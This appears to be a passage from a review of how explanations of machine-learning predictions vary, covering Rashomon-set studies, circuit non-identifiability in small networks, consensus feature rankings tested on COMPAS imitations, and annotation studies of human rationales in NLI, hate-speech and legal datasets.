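*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) trained models to find the object that caused a car's action, such as a pedestrian who made it stop. The data came from 2,131 real street scenes in which people had labelled the relevant objects. Each scene was represented as a graph of objects linked by spatial relations, such as how far apart they were and how they moved over five video frames.

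Spieker and colleagues compared gradient-boosted decision trees, which processed the car and one other object at a time, with graph neural networks, which processed the whole scene. They trained 100 tree models and 116 networks with different random seeds, and kept the models that reached at least 95% of the best model's validation performance. This left all 100 tree models and 32 of the networks. For each scene, they ranked about 40 features of the chosen object by estimated Shapley value. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all models rank the features identically and near 0 if the rankings have nothing in common.

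| Model class | Average W, all predictions | Average W, correct predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Graph neural networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For m models, the average rank correlation between two of them is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). Over all predictions, this is about 0.31 for the trees and 0.04 for the networks, so one network's ranking is almost no help in predicting another's. But these predictions include cases where the models chose different objects, and we would expect different answers to have different reasons. The column for correct predictions is therefore the better test, and agreement there is still low. The rise in the networks' W from 0.07 to 0.14 may partly be an artefact, because random rankings by m models have an average W of 1/m, which is higher when fewer models get a scene right.

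The models agreed better on which features belonged at the top, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9. Spieker and colleagues found this reassuring, because it meant the models agreed on the main reasons and differed on the minor ones. But this may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the version of kappa they cite fixes chance agreement at one half when there are two categories, here "important" and "not important". If two models each pick one of 42 features at random as important, they will agree on about 95% of the features, because both leave most of them out, and this version of kappa will be about 0.91.

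We cannot tell from the study whether the models found different good reasons or some relied on accidents of the training data. Spieker and colleagues point out that a car may have two causes to stop, such as a person on the crosswalk and a ball rolling into the street, and their dataset lacks the information to settle such cases. They propose asking what reasons a good model could have for a prediction, instead of why a particular model made it. That question is sensible for someone studying the task, but a crash investigator still needs to know why the model in the car made its prediction.

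### Which part of training causes the disagreement

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness in training. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights, only the order of the training data, or only dropout, which switches off random units during training. In a fourth kind of pool, they varied all three. They did this for three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and simulated waveforms) and two image datasets.

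From each pool, they kept the networks whose accuracy was within a chosen margin (0.1 to 3 percentage points) of the best. They then paired networks that predicted the same class for the same input and measured how many of their most important features the two shared. They repeated this with four attribution methods, which give each feature an importance score, and with cut-offs from the top 5% to the top 25% of features.

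Matching the predictions was necessary because equally accurate models can make different predictions. For up to about half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at least two of the near-best networks disagreed about the class.

On the tabular data, networks with different initial weights generally shared fewer top features than networks that differed only in data order or dropout. The gap was smaller on images. Apicella and colleagues used a simple network for the tables and a convolutional one for the images, so they could not tell whether the data or the architecture made the gap smaller.

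The number of good models did not reliably indicate how much they disagreed. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights spread the accuracies more widely. This usually left fewer networks close to the best, but these disagreed more in both their predictions and their top features. A small Rashomon set can therefore contain more varied reasons than a large one.

None of these datasets contains text, which most research on rationales uses. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) applies a similar design to text classifiers. It fine-tuned a language model 200 times with different seeds, kept the versions whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and compared them only on texts that all of them labelled alike. The explanation method uses no random sampling, so any differences between explanations must come from the models. Apicella and colleagues also cite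 earlier work by Bogaert and colleagues on journalistic texts, in which language models with similar performance could have substantially different explanations for the same input.

### Different attributions do not prove different mechanisms

Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap between two models' attributions does not prove that the models work differently inside. One reason is that when features are nearly tied in importance, a tiny change can push one out of the top group, as with the credit scores. Attribution methods also give different results for the same model, so part of any difference may come from the method.

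The opposite mistake is possible too, since models that follow different rules can have identical Shapley values, as the two-word classifier showed.

Better evidence comes from changing the conditions and observing how the models behave. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) did this with policies, which choose an action at each step of a task. It used formal verification to confirm that several policies behaved identically in the original environment, and found that their attributions differed. When the environment changed, the policies behaved differently. The attributions had reflected a real difference between the policies that no behavioral test in the original environment could have revealed.

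### Many circuits in one tiny network

Multiple explanations can also arise without retraining, as Méloux and colleagues showed with tiny logic networks. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

For each possible circuit, they deleted everything outside it and checked whether the circuit alone still computed XOR. 85 circuits did so perfectly. They then tried to read each of these as a series of logic gates, working layer by layer and listing every gate that fitted a neuron's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

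Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR. For example, one checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, while another checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". They tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal values and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

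These counts could be too high or too low. A circuit only had to be sufficient, not minimal, so some of the 85 may contain others, just as {superb, sharp} contains {superb}. The search also left out readings in which several neurons together represent one gate.

In experiments with other logic functions, widening the two hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but did not make the explanation unique.

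Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. They acknowledge that these networks are far from a large language model, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

Several explanations may serve equally well if they only need to predict what a network will do or help someone control it. Having more than one matters more to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs. Choosing the simplest candidate did not settle that question in these experiments.

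### Noise, or a question with several answers

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the huge number of spots tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining AI models has similar problems, and that we should treat explanations as statistical estimates. The paper distinguishes four ways in which they can fail:

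- Estimation error: the result changes with the seed, the data sample or the settings.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the quantity measured is not the one that the claim is about.

Li's reversed features probably come from estimation error, and the XOR circuits are a case of non-identifiability. More data can reduce estimation error. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, took the three best kinds of model for each of five tabular datasets, trained them on samples of increasing size and compared their Shapley values. The explanations varied a lot with fewer than 128 training examples and gradually converged as the samples grew. They did not test neural networks.

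*The Dead Salmons* separates two causes of non-identifiability. Underspecification means that many explanations fit the same observations, and the main remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed, for example by requiring them to be simple. Overdetermination means that the network contains several pathways that are each enough to produce the output. The remedy is to test the network further, usually by intervening on its parts.

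The paper works through a minimal case of overdetermination. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Suppose we test a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same. Then {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass. A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Because A and B play identical roles, no preference that treats them alike can break the tie.

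If X is 0 but A is forced to 1, the real network outputs 1, while the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} remains.

This network has the same structure as the classifier that accepts either "superb" or "sharp". The unique answer is that it has two sufficient pathways, which a choice between {A} and {B} would have hidden. If we had run only the simple deletion test, we should report that either pathway fits, and not pick one. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found had already passed an interventional test of this kind.

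*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends running every method on untrained networks with random weights. In one experiment, it trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the internal layers of the language model BERT. The classifiers did better than guessing on every layer, but on no layer did they do significantly better than classifiers trained on the same layer of 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. This is presumably because the information that a review's words carry about its sentiment is still there after they pass through random layers. So before we count something as one of several good explanations of a trained model, we should check that the method doesn't also find it in an untrained one.

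### Keeping what all good models agree on

Instead of choosing among good models, Laberge and colleagues keep only the claims about a prediction that hold for all of them. They check three kinds of claim, in this order:

1. The prediction is above (or below) the average.
2. A given feature pushed it up (or down).
3. One feature mattered more than another.

The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unordered. In all five models in Li's table, inquiries matter more than history, and history matters more than utilisation and delinquencies. The method would leave those last two unranked relative to each other. Their true values are 25 and 24, so it would miss that utilisation matters slightly more, but it would not state anything false.

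One cannot list all the good models one by one if there are infinitely many. Laberge and colleagues instead search for the good model that goes furthest against a claim. Feature i is less important than feature j by consensus if

the largest value of (importance of i − importance of j) over all good models ≤ 0

They can calculate this maximum exactly for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. They also have methods for kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks, whose Rashomon sets may be too large to estimate realistically.

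Laberge and colleagues tried the method on COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS had given a score of 6 to a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences and a score of 3 to a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences. They trained models to imitate such scores and asked what explained the gap. In the best-fitting model, race was one of the reasons for the younger man's higher score. In other models with at most 2% more training loss, race had the opposite effect. In every model within that 2% limit, age raised his score and no other feature mattered more. The partial order therefore includes age but leaves out race.

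A missing claim means only that at least two good models disagree, so the lack of a claim about race is not evidence that COMPAS ignores it. The imitations also used seven features, whereas COMPAS takes 137 factors into account, and Laberge and colleagues present the case as a proof of concept.

The number of claims that can be kept depends on the tolerance for error, and there is no settled way to choose it. A larger tolerance admits more models, and a claim is dropped if it fails for any one of them. In a test on income data, Laberge and colleagues allowed about three percentage points more error than the best model had, which left 54% of the statements that could have been made from a single model.

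Requiring unanimity lets one model overrule 999 others, but it prevents the circular rankings that majority voting can produce. Suppose three models rank three features as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Laberge and colleagues also argue that one dissenting model is enough to put a claim in doubt if it is as accurate as the rest.

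Even when all the good models agree, they may be relying on the same shortcut, like the surgical ink in the skin-cancer images. A consensus also covers only what the good models have in common, so it can leave out something that the model in use relies on.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead narrows the Rashomon set during training by fixing in advance which concepts a model can use in its explanations, how to calculate their contributions, and what it means for a concept to be absent. Training runs still end with different parameters. Fixing these choices makes the explanations of two runs easier to compare, but doesn't by itself guarantee that they will agree.

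### What this means for human references

Suppose 100 equally accurate classifiers label the film review "The acting is superb and the script is sharp" as positive. Forty rely only on "superb" and 60 only on "sharp", and the explanation method correctly reports which word each classifier uses. Their average token F1 is 0.4 if the reference is {superb} and 0.6 if it is {sharp}. A researcher who trained only one of these classifiers would get either 0 or 1, depending on the random seed. Retraining a few times and reporting the spread of scores would at least reveal this variation.

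Neither average measures the quality of the reference. An annotator who marks "superb" is giving a reason for the label, not predicting what a classifier will use. "Superb" would still be praise even if all 100 classifiers relied on "sharp". Disagreement between attribution methods isn't evidence against the annotator either, because those methods estimate something about the model.

Researchers can test whether a human reference is valid, or whether it is the only valid one, by asking other people for their reasons, or by giving a model only the marked words and seeing whether it still answers correctly.

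## Annotation studies: how often people give different reasons for the same answer

The simplest way to find out whether an answer has more than one good reason is to ask several people for their reasons. Researchers have collected highlights and written explanations, mostly for hate-speech detection and natural language inference (NLI). The race-dog example is an NLI item, a pair of sentences labeled as entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction or neutral.

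### Measuring agreement on highlights

Studies of highlights often report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works for any number of annotators:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Each annotator decides whether to mark each word. Observed disagreement is the chance that two annotators decide differently about the same word. Expected disagreement is the chance that two decisions drawn at random from the whole pool differ, whatever words they belong to. Alpha is 1 if everyone marks the same words, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

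The film review has nine words, so annotators A, B and C make 27 decisions, 6 to mark a word and 21 to leave it unmarked. They split two against one on four words ("acting", "superb", "script" and "sharp"), so two of the three pairs of annotators disagree on each of those words.

observed disagreement = (4 × 2/3) / 9 = 8/27, or about 0.30

expected disagreement = (2 × 6 × 21) / (27 × 26) = 14/39, or about 0.36

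Alpha is therefore about 0.17, even though all three highlights are good reasons for the right label. Like token F1, alpha doesn't distinguish valid differences from mistakes. A value this low would usually count as poor agreement, and many projects would respond by rewriting the guidelines or replacing an annotator.

### Agreement in four datasets

Muscato and colleagues give figures for two hate-speech datasets. HateXplain has about 20,000 English posts with three annotators each, and HateBRXplain has about 7,000 Portuguese comments on Brazilian politicians with two expert annotators each. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) gives figures for samples from SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical).

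| Dataset | Annotators | Alpha for labels | Alpha for highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 3 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain | 2 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| SST-2 (195 texts) | 2 | not given | 0.84 |
| CoLA (51 texts) | 2 | not given | 0.64 |

Mihaila gives 0.46 rather than 0.49 for the HateXplain highlights, a difference too small to affect the conclusion. Muscato and colleagues also compared annotators by intersection over union (IOU) and found averages of 0.35 for HateXplain and 0.67 for HateBRXplain. If we scored one HateXplain annotator's whole highlight against another's and required an IOU above 0.5, a pair with the average IOU would fail.

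Some of this disagreement over words reflects disagreement over the label. In one HateXplain post attacking supporters of immigration, two annotators chose "hate speech", and their highlights share five of the six words that either of them marked. The third annotator chose "offensive", left out "illegal" and added "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". That highlight has an IOU of only 5/9 with one of the others and 4/9 with the other.

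The agreement figures for SST-2 and CoLA are probably too high. Mihaila's main text describes two people annotating the test sets independently, but according to the appendix, they checked highlights that a language model had already produced. Every machine-made mark that both checkers leave alone counts as agreement. If a machine had marked {superb, sharp} in the film review, A, B and C might all have accepted those marks, and alpha would have been 1 instead of 0.17. Mihaila attributes the high agreement on SST-2 to clear sentiment words such as "excellent" and "terrible". That may also be true, but we can't separate the two explanations without highlights that people made from scratch.

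### Two legal experts

Specialists don't necessarily agree more. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023), two experts in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant invoked, the experts predicted whether the court would find a violation and marked the text that supported their prediction. This produced 76 case-article pairs.

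Agreement was low, with Cohen's kappa averaging 0.24 and ranging from −0.03 to 0.56. (With two annotators, kappa and alpha are usually close. For A and C in the film review, kappa is 0.36 and alpha is 0.39.) One expert marked an average of 485 of the roughly 2,764 words in each pair, and the other marked 373. This difference explains little of the disagreement, because kappa would still have been about 0.85 if the second expert had marked only words that the first also marked.

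Xu and colleagues then looked for circumstances in which the experts agreed more or less.

| Circumstance | Mean kappa where it applies | Mean kappa elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The court's database left out the allegation, usually because it was a subsidiary one | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| The allegation concerned Article 6, the right to a fair trial | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| The judges' vote was split | 0.34 | 0.22 |
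| The experts predicted different outcomes | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| The court listed the case as a key case | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Only one expert already knew the case | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The first four differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. Agreement was also lower for cases with more paragraphs of facts (a correlation of −0.27). Xu and colleagues conclude that the experts disagreed mainly because the task left out legal context. For example, Article 6 has many parts, and the experts were not told which part the applicant relied on. With different parts in mind, one expert could reasonably have marked facts about a delay and the other facts about access to a lawyer.

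The result for different predictions is odd, because one would expect people who predict opposite outcomes to mark different facts. The paper is also inconsistent about which group is which. Xu and colleagues interpret the result as the table does, but their description of the method assigns the value 1 to pairs with the *same* prediction, which would reverse the two columns. The averages suggest that the table is correct. An overall mean of 0.24 implies that only about one pair in seven belongs to the group with 0.34, and the rest to the group with 0.23. If the columns were reversed, that small group would be the pairs who made the same prediction, and it is hard to believe that two experts agreed on a yes/no outcome so rarely.

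If so, the experts had a mean kappa of only 0.23 when they predicted the same outcome, the case that matters most here. Agreement was higher when they predicted different outcomes, and they told Xu and colleagues that they might have picked the same facts but interpreted them differently. But this comparison is based on around a dozen pairs and was one of seven tests, so the higher agreement could easily be due to chance.

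### What instructions change

The legal study suggests that people agree less when the task is vague, but it is not an experiment on instructions. The Article 6 cases may differ from the others in many ways. A proper test would be to give the same texts to two groups with different instructions and compare what they mark.

e-SNLI provides a clearer example of a rule that shapes highlights. Its makers let annotators mark words only in the second sentence when the label was neutral. *LiTEx* later found that explanations pointing out missing information had very few marked words in the first sentence. The paper treats this as a sign that different kinds of reasoning leave different marks. But most of these explanations belong to neutral items, where annotators could not mark the first sentence at all, so the rule would produce much of this pattern by itself.

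Instructions can hide alternative reasons as well as create differences between annotators. Suppose we told A, B and C to mark all the praise in the film review instead of just enough to support the label. They might all mark {acting, superb, script, sharp}, and alpha would rise from 0.17 to 1. The review would still contain two separate reasons to call it positive, but each annotator would have merged them into one highlight, and a model that marked only {script, sharp} would now lose points for recall.

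### LiveNLI: explaining one's own label

Written explanations make it easier to tell whether people had different reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) was the first NLI study to focus on this. They call an explanation ecologically valid if the same person chose the label and explained it, which was not the case in e-SNLI.

The LiveNLI dataset has 122 items and 1,415 explanations, at least ten per item, written by 48 native English speakers. The annotators could choose more than one label. They marked the words most relevant to their explanation and were told to add new information, not just repeat the sentences.

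Jiang and colleagues found 16 instances, in about 13% of the items, where people chose the same label but gave very different explanations. They counted two explanations as different if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. In the first sentence of one item, most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. In the second, he has a very large following among pundits because of this view. One annotator chose neutral because "most pundits" could mean two out of three. Another chose neutral because the pundits might follow him for some other reason.

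These two annotators were answering different questions: whether the following is large, and whether his view is the cause of it. Linguists call the question being answered the "question under discussion", and Jiang and colleagues found that it contributed to disagreement over labels in 28 of the 122 items. The reasons in this example are also hard to count, because the first annotator also mentioned the second one's point, so one explanation contains the other.

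We shouldn't read 13% as the rate for ordinary texts. Jiang and colleagues chose 110 of the 122 items because at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed on the label. They also counted only "very different" explanations, so the figure excludes smaller differences.

### LiTEx: types of reasoning

*LiTEx* gets a much higher figure by using a different definition. It took 1,002 random items from e-SNLI, each with three explanations of the same label, and assigned every explanation to one of eight types:

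- Six types rely on the text: whether two expressions refer to the same thing, sentence structure, word meaning, implied meaning, missing information, and logical conflict.
- Two types rely on outside knowledge: widely known facts, and inferences from norms or typical behaviour.

In 613 of the items (61.2%), the explanations drew on more than one type.

| Label | Items | One type | Two types | Three or more types | More than one type |
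|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 345 | 22.0% | 51.9% | 26.1% | 78.0% |
| Neutral | 327 | 52.3% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 47.7% |
| Contradiction | 330 | 43.0% | 47.3% | 9.7% | 57.0% |
| All | 1,002 | 38.8% | 47.3% | 13.9% | 61.2% |

Explanations for neutral items probably vary least because the same reason fits nearly all of these items: the first sentence doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the second is true. People can explain entailment in more ways, such as by pointing to a synonym, a rearranged sentence or a fact about the world.

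The types don't always correspond to separate reasons, though. In one item, the first sentence describes a person standing outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the second describes the person as near a pile of coconuts. One explanation is that being "with" the pile implies being near it. Another is that if the person is with the pile on the ground, they are near it. *LiTEx* classes the first as word meaning and the second as inference from outside knowledge, but they are almost the same reason. Because of cases like this, 61.2% is too high as an estimate of the share of items with different reasons.

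The types can also hide real differences, because two people can use the same kind of reasoning to make different points. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower.

Two features of the method could also inflate the figure. First, the researchers split long explanations into parts, so one person could supply two types alone. But this added only 102 parts to the original 3,006 explanations, and even if we discount 102 items, 51% of the items still have more than one type. Second, coding errors could make explanations of the same type count as different types. One person coded the main set, and a second coder agreed well with that person on a separate sample of 201 explanations (kappa 0.86). They had the most trouble separating facts from inferences.

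*LiTEx* has examples of identical highlights with different reasons, and of different highlights with the same reason. In one item, two people both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top" to explain the same label. One wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other wrote that people don't wear tank tops in Alaska. These are individual examples, so we don't know how common either case is.

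### Does sharing a label mean sharing a reason?

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the eight types to two datasets in which people explained labels they had chosen themselves. For LiveNLI, Hong and colleagues compared the four annotators with the most items in common. In the other dataset, *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled and explained 500 items. Hong and colleagues grouped the items by how the four labels were split and calculated how often two explanations were of the same type.

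| Labels from the four annotators | Same type of reasoning, VariErr NLI | Same type of reasoning, LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 76% | 62% |
| Three against one | 60% | 56% |
| Two against two | 56% | 60% |
| Two, one and one | 50% | 54% |

When all four people chose the same label (first row), two of them still used different types of reasoning 24% of the time in VariErr NLI and 38% in LiveNLI. In LiveNLI, types of reasoning differed only slightly less often on these unanimous items than on items where people chose all three labels.

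Hong and colleagues also compared pairs of annotators. Two people who used the same type of reasoning mostly chose the same label, but those who chose the same label agreed less on the type of reasoning. The comparison used kappa, so this asymmetry isn't just a result of having eight types and only three labels. But some of it may come from how the types are defined. Someone who writes that the text doesn't mention something has almost said "neutral", so that type naturally predicts the label. Hong and colleagues take the asymmetry as a reason to collect explanations along with labels, which seems right even if the definitions explain part of it.

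There are exceptions. One text describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in the management of an agency, and the second sentence claims that the hunches were unrealistic. Three of the four LiveNLI annotators chose contradiction, for these reasons:

1. Someone planning to write about a topic probably knows enough to form realistic opinions about it.
2. The author gave evidence for the hunches, so they were probably realistic.
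3. The text does not state that the hunches were unrealistic.

The fourth annotator chose neutral, also because the text gives no information on the matter. The third and fourth explanations are therefore of the same type but support different labels. The first two explanations are inferences from outside knowledge, but one is about the author's expertise and the other is about the evidence.

Annotators also favoured different types of explanation. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inference from outside knowledge in 54% of explanations, and two others did so in 20% and 16%. They may reason differently, or they may only have different habits when writing explanations.

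Instructions may also affect which types of explanation people give. The most common type in VariErr NLI was missing information, while in LiveNLI, where the instructions asked for new information, it was inference from outside knowledge. This is consistent with annotators following the instructions, but the two datasets also have different annotators and items, and Hong and colleagues list all three differences as possible causes.

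### The same people, first with a caption and then with a picture

The comparisons above are between different people, but *In the Eye of the Beholder* compared how the same person judged a statement against a text and against an image. Its dataset, VariNLI-VE, has 225 NLI items whose first sentence is a photograph's caption and whose original label was neutral. Five people judged each item, first with the caption and later with the photograph.

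Of the 850 pairs of explanations, the person kept the label but changed the reason in 157, kept both in 234, and changed both in 414. The remaining 45 were unclear or fitted none of these patterns. Among the 391 pairs where the label stayed the same and the reasons were clear, the reason changed in 40%. A second coder checked 101 of the pairs and agreed on 89% of them (kappa 0.74).

This 40% covers only 170 of the 225 items, because the researchers coded only those on which disagreement had shifted between caption and photograph. Another 28 items had exactly the same distribution of labels both times. Including them would add 140 pairs, and if all 140 kept both label and reason, the share would fall to about 30%.

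The evidence had also changed. A photograph can show things that a caption leaves out, and people could not have cited those things before seeing it. The study therefore doesn't measure how often people would change their reason if they saw the same caption twice, which we would need to know before treating a person's rationale as a stable fact about that person.

### Carelessness or real variation?

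Many of these differences could be mistakes, since annotators get tired, misread sentences and write things that make no sense. If two explanations differ because one of them is bad, the answer may still have only one good reason. The annotator who chose contradiction because the text "did not state" that the hunches were unrealistic may be an example, since that is a reason to choose neutral.

Jiang and colleagues looked for misreadings in LiveNLI and found six, on three items. All six led to a different label from the other annotators', so they don't explain why people who chose the same label gave different reasons. But an explanation doesn't always reveal that its writer misread the text. They also couldn't rely on the usual quality check of removing people who get control questions wrong, because people can have good reasons for different answers to these questions.

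Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed VariErr NLI to separate mistakes from real variation. In the first round, the four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations, one for each label they gave. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. An explanation passed the peer test if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it.

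| | Explanations left | Different labels left, over all items | Alpha for labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 1,933 | 878 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by the writer | 1,712 (88.6%) | 749 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by most peers | 1,601 (82.8%) | 642 | 0.69 |

People therefore rejected 11.4% of their own explanations, and their peers rejected 17.2%. Some of the rejected explanations were careless. One annotator explained a label for a text about Jesuits in Asia by writing that both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand". This has nothing to do with the text, and all four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected it.

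Weber-Genzel and colleagues call a label an error if no one who chose it still accepts their own explanation. By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. They also describe 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) as self-identified errors. This must be the number of items with at least one explanation that its writer rejected, because 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 items. The corresponding figure for peers is 258 items (51.6%).

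The sceptic is partly right. Removing rejected explanations raised agreement on labels considerably, so a good deal of the disagreement came from mistakes. But peers accepted most explanations. The average number of explanations per label rose from 2.2 before the second round to 2.5 among those accepted, probably because labels with only one supporter were the most likely to disappear.

The surviving explanations don't always give different reasons. In an item about the price of newspaper inserts, one annotator chose neutral because the text gives only the lowest possible price, and another because it doesn't give the maximum. Everyone accepted both explanations, but they make the same point. We would need to count the accepted pairs that support the same label with different reasons. One could calculate a version of this count by combining the validity judgements with the types of reasoning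 that Hong and colleagues assigned to the same explanations.

Until then, a rough calculation can limit how much of the variation mistakes could explain. Suppose 17.2% of the explanations in *LiTEx* are bad, the rate at which peers rejected explanations in VariErr NLI. Each item has three explanations, so at most 52% of the items could contain a bad one, and only if no item had two. That is less than the 61.2% with more than one type of reasoning. Mistakes at this rate could explain much of the variation, but only if nearly every bad explanation created a difference that wasn't otherwise there.

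Whether a label counts as a mistake also depends on who judges it. In the item about newspaper inserts, the price is 5 or 6 cents in the first sentence and goes as high as $5 in the second. One annotator chose contradiction because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected this explanation, while two of the other three accepted it, so the label is an error only if the annotator's own judgement is used.

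Neither judgement is fully independent. Annotators read everyone's explanations before judging their own, so a colleague's argument may have changed their mind, and they may have recognised their own work. The group was also small. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) lists three master's students and a postdoctoral researcher, aged 22 to 33. People with other backgrounds might accept different reasons.

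The second round nevertheless shows that people usually accept someone else's explanation, even though they often write different ones from scratch. Agreement figures can't show this. An annotator who gives one reason for a label is evidently not claiming that it's the only good one. If we score a model only against the reason an annotator happened to write, we may reject reasons that the same annotator would have accepted.

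### Labels supplied in advance and labels people choose

The studies differ in who chose the label, and this affects what their explanations can tell us.

| Study | How the texts were chosen | Who chose the label | What it is best suited to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LiTEx* | At random from e-SNLI | Someone else | How many kinds of reason people can offer for one label |
| LiveNLI | Mostly for disagreement over labels | The explainer | Why people chose a label, including the same one |
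| VariErr NLI | From items with disagreement over labels | The explainer | Whether people accept each other's reasons |
| VariNLI-VE | Originally neutral, with a photograph | The explainer | Whether one person's reason changes with the evidence |
| Legal study | From recent court cases | The explainer | Whether experts mark the same facts |

If annotators receive the label in advance, they all explain the same answer, so their reasons are easy to compare. But some of them might have chosen another label. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation*, an earlier paper on LiveNLI, notes that people are biased against explanations for labels they disagree with. Someone who has to defend such a label may give a weak reason, or one they would never have thought of otherwise. The variety in *LiTEx* may therefore include reasons that nobody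 found convincing.

When people choose their own label, they explain a judgement they made, but only the people who chose a given label can explain it. If ten people judge an item and three choose neutral, there are only three explanations of that label to compare, and a second good reason can easily go unmentioned. Researchers also tend to pick disputed items for these studies because they are interested in disagreement over labels. As a result, the only study here with a random sample of ordinary items is the one that gave people the labels.

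Which design is better depends on what the rationales are for. A set-valued reference requires reasons that people accept as valid, and it doesn't matter much whether those reasons led anyone to the label. Explanations of supplied labels can therefore be used if other people check them. Comparing how models and people reason requires explanations from people who chose the label themselves, preferably more than one from each person. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses VariErr NLI, describes the dataset's second round as valuable because it allows researchers to measure how consistent each annotator is, as well as how far annotators differ. If someone gives a different reason the second time, the difference between two people may be no larger than the difference between one person's two answers.

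## Tests of human rationales on models: do the marked words suffice?

Researchers can test human highlights the same way they test machine ones. The sufficiency test keeps only the marked words, and the comprehensiveness test removes them. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) ran both tests on six datasets in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*.

Four of the datasets come from ERASER: Movie Reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. The fifth, WikiAttack, consists of Wikipedia comments in which annotators marked personal attacks. The sixth, SST, consists of short excerpts from film reviews in which people rated the sentiment of every phrase but did not mark rationales. Carton and colleagues used an algorithm to turn these ratings into highlights. It picked phrases with strong sentiment, whether or not they agreed with the label of the whole excerpt.

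They tested logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM (an older kind of neural network that processes text word by word) and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that was the most accurate of the four. They also reversed ERASER's sufficiency score, so that 1 is the best value and 0 is the worst.

Human rationales often scored poorly. Their comprehensiveness in RoBERTa was only 0.3 to 0.5, and on five of the six datasets their sufficiency was lower in RoBERTa than in logistic regression or random forests. They therefore seemed to suit RoBERTa less well, even though it was the better model.

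### A missing album title and a missed insult

One FEVER item asks whether a text supports the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The text names the album in its first sentence and continues, "It was released on July 1, 1997". The human rationale leaves out the album title, so the words given to the model don't show what "it" refers to. The rationale's sufficiency was 0.005.

In one WikiAttack item, the commenter insults another editor twice, but the annotator marked only one of the insults. That insult alone was enough to preserve the prediction (sufficiency 1.0), and removing it made almost no difference (comprehensiveness 0.001) because the other insult remained.

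The album title is necessary context regardless of the instructions, but whether the missed insult is a mistake depends on them. WikiAttack's annotators had to mark every attack, so this highlight is incomplete. An annotator asked only for enough evidence could have stopped after one insult. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) allows for this in its scoring. Neither its annotators nor its language models had to mark all the evidence, so it pairs up their marked passages as well as possible before scoring them, to avoid penalising the side that marked fewer.

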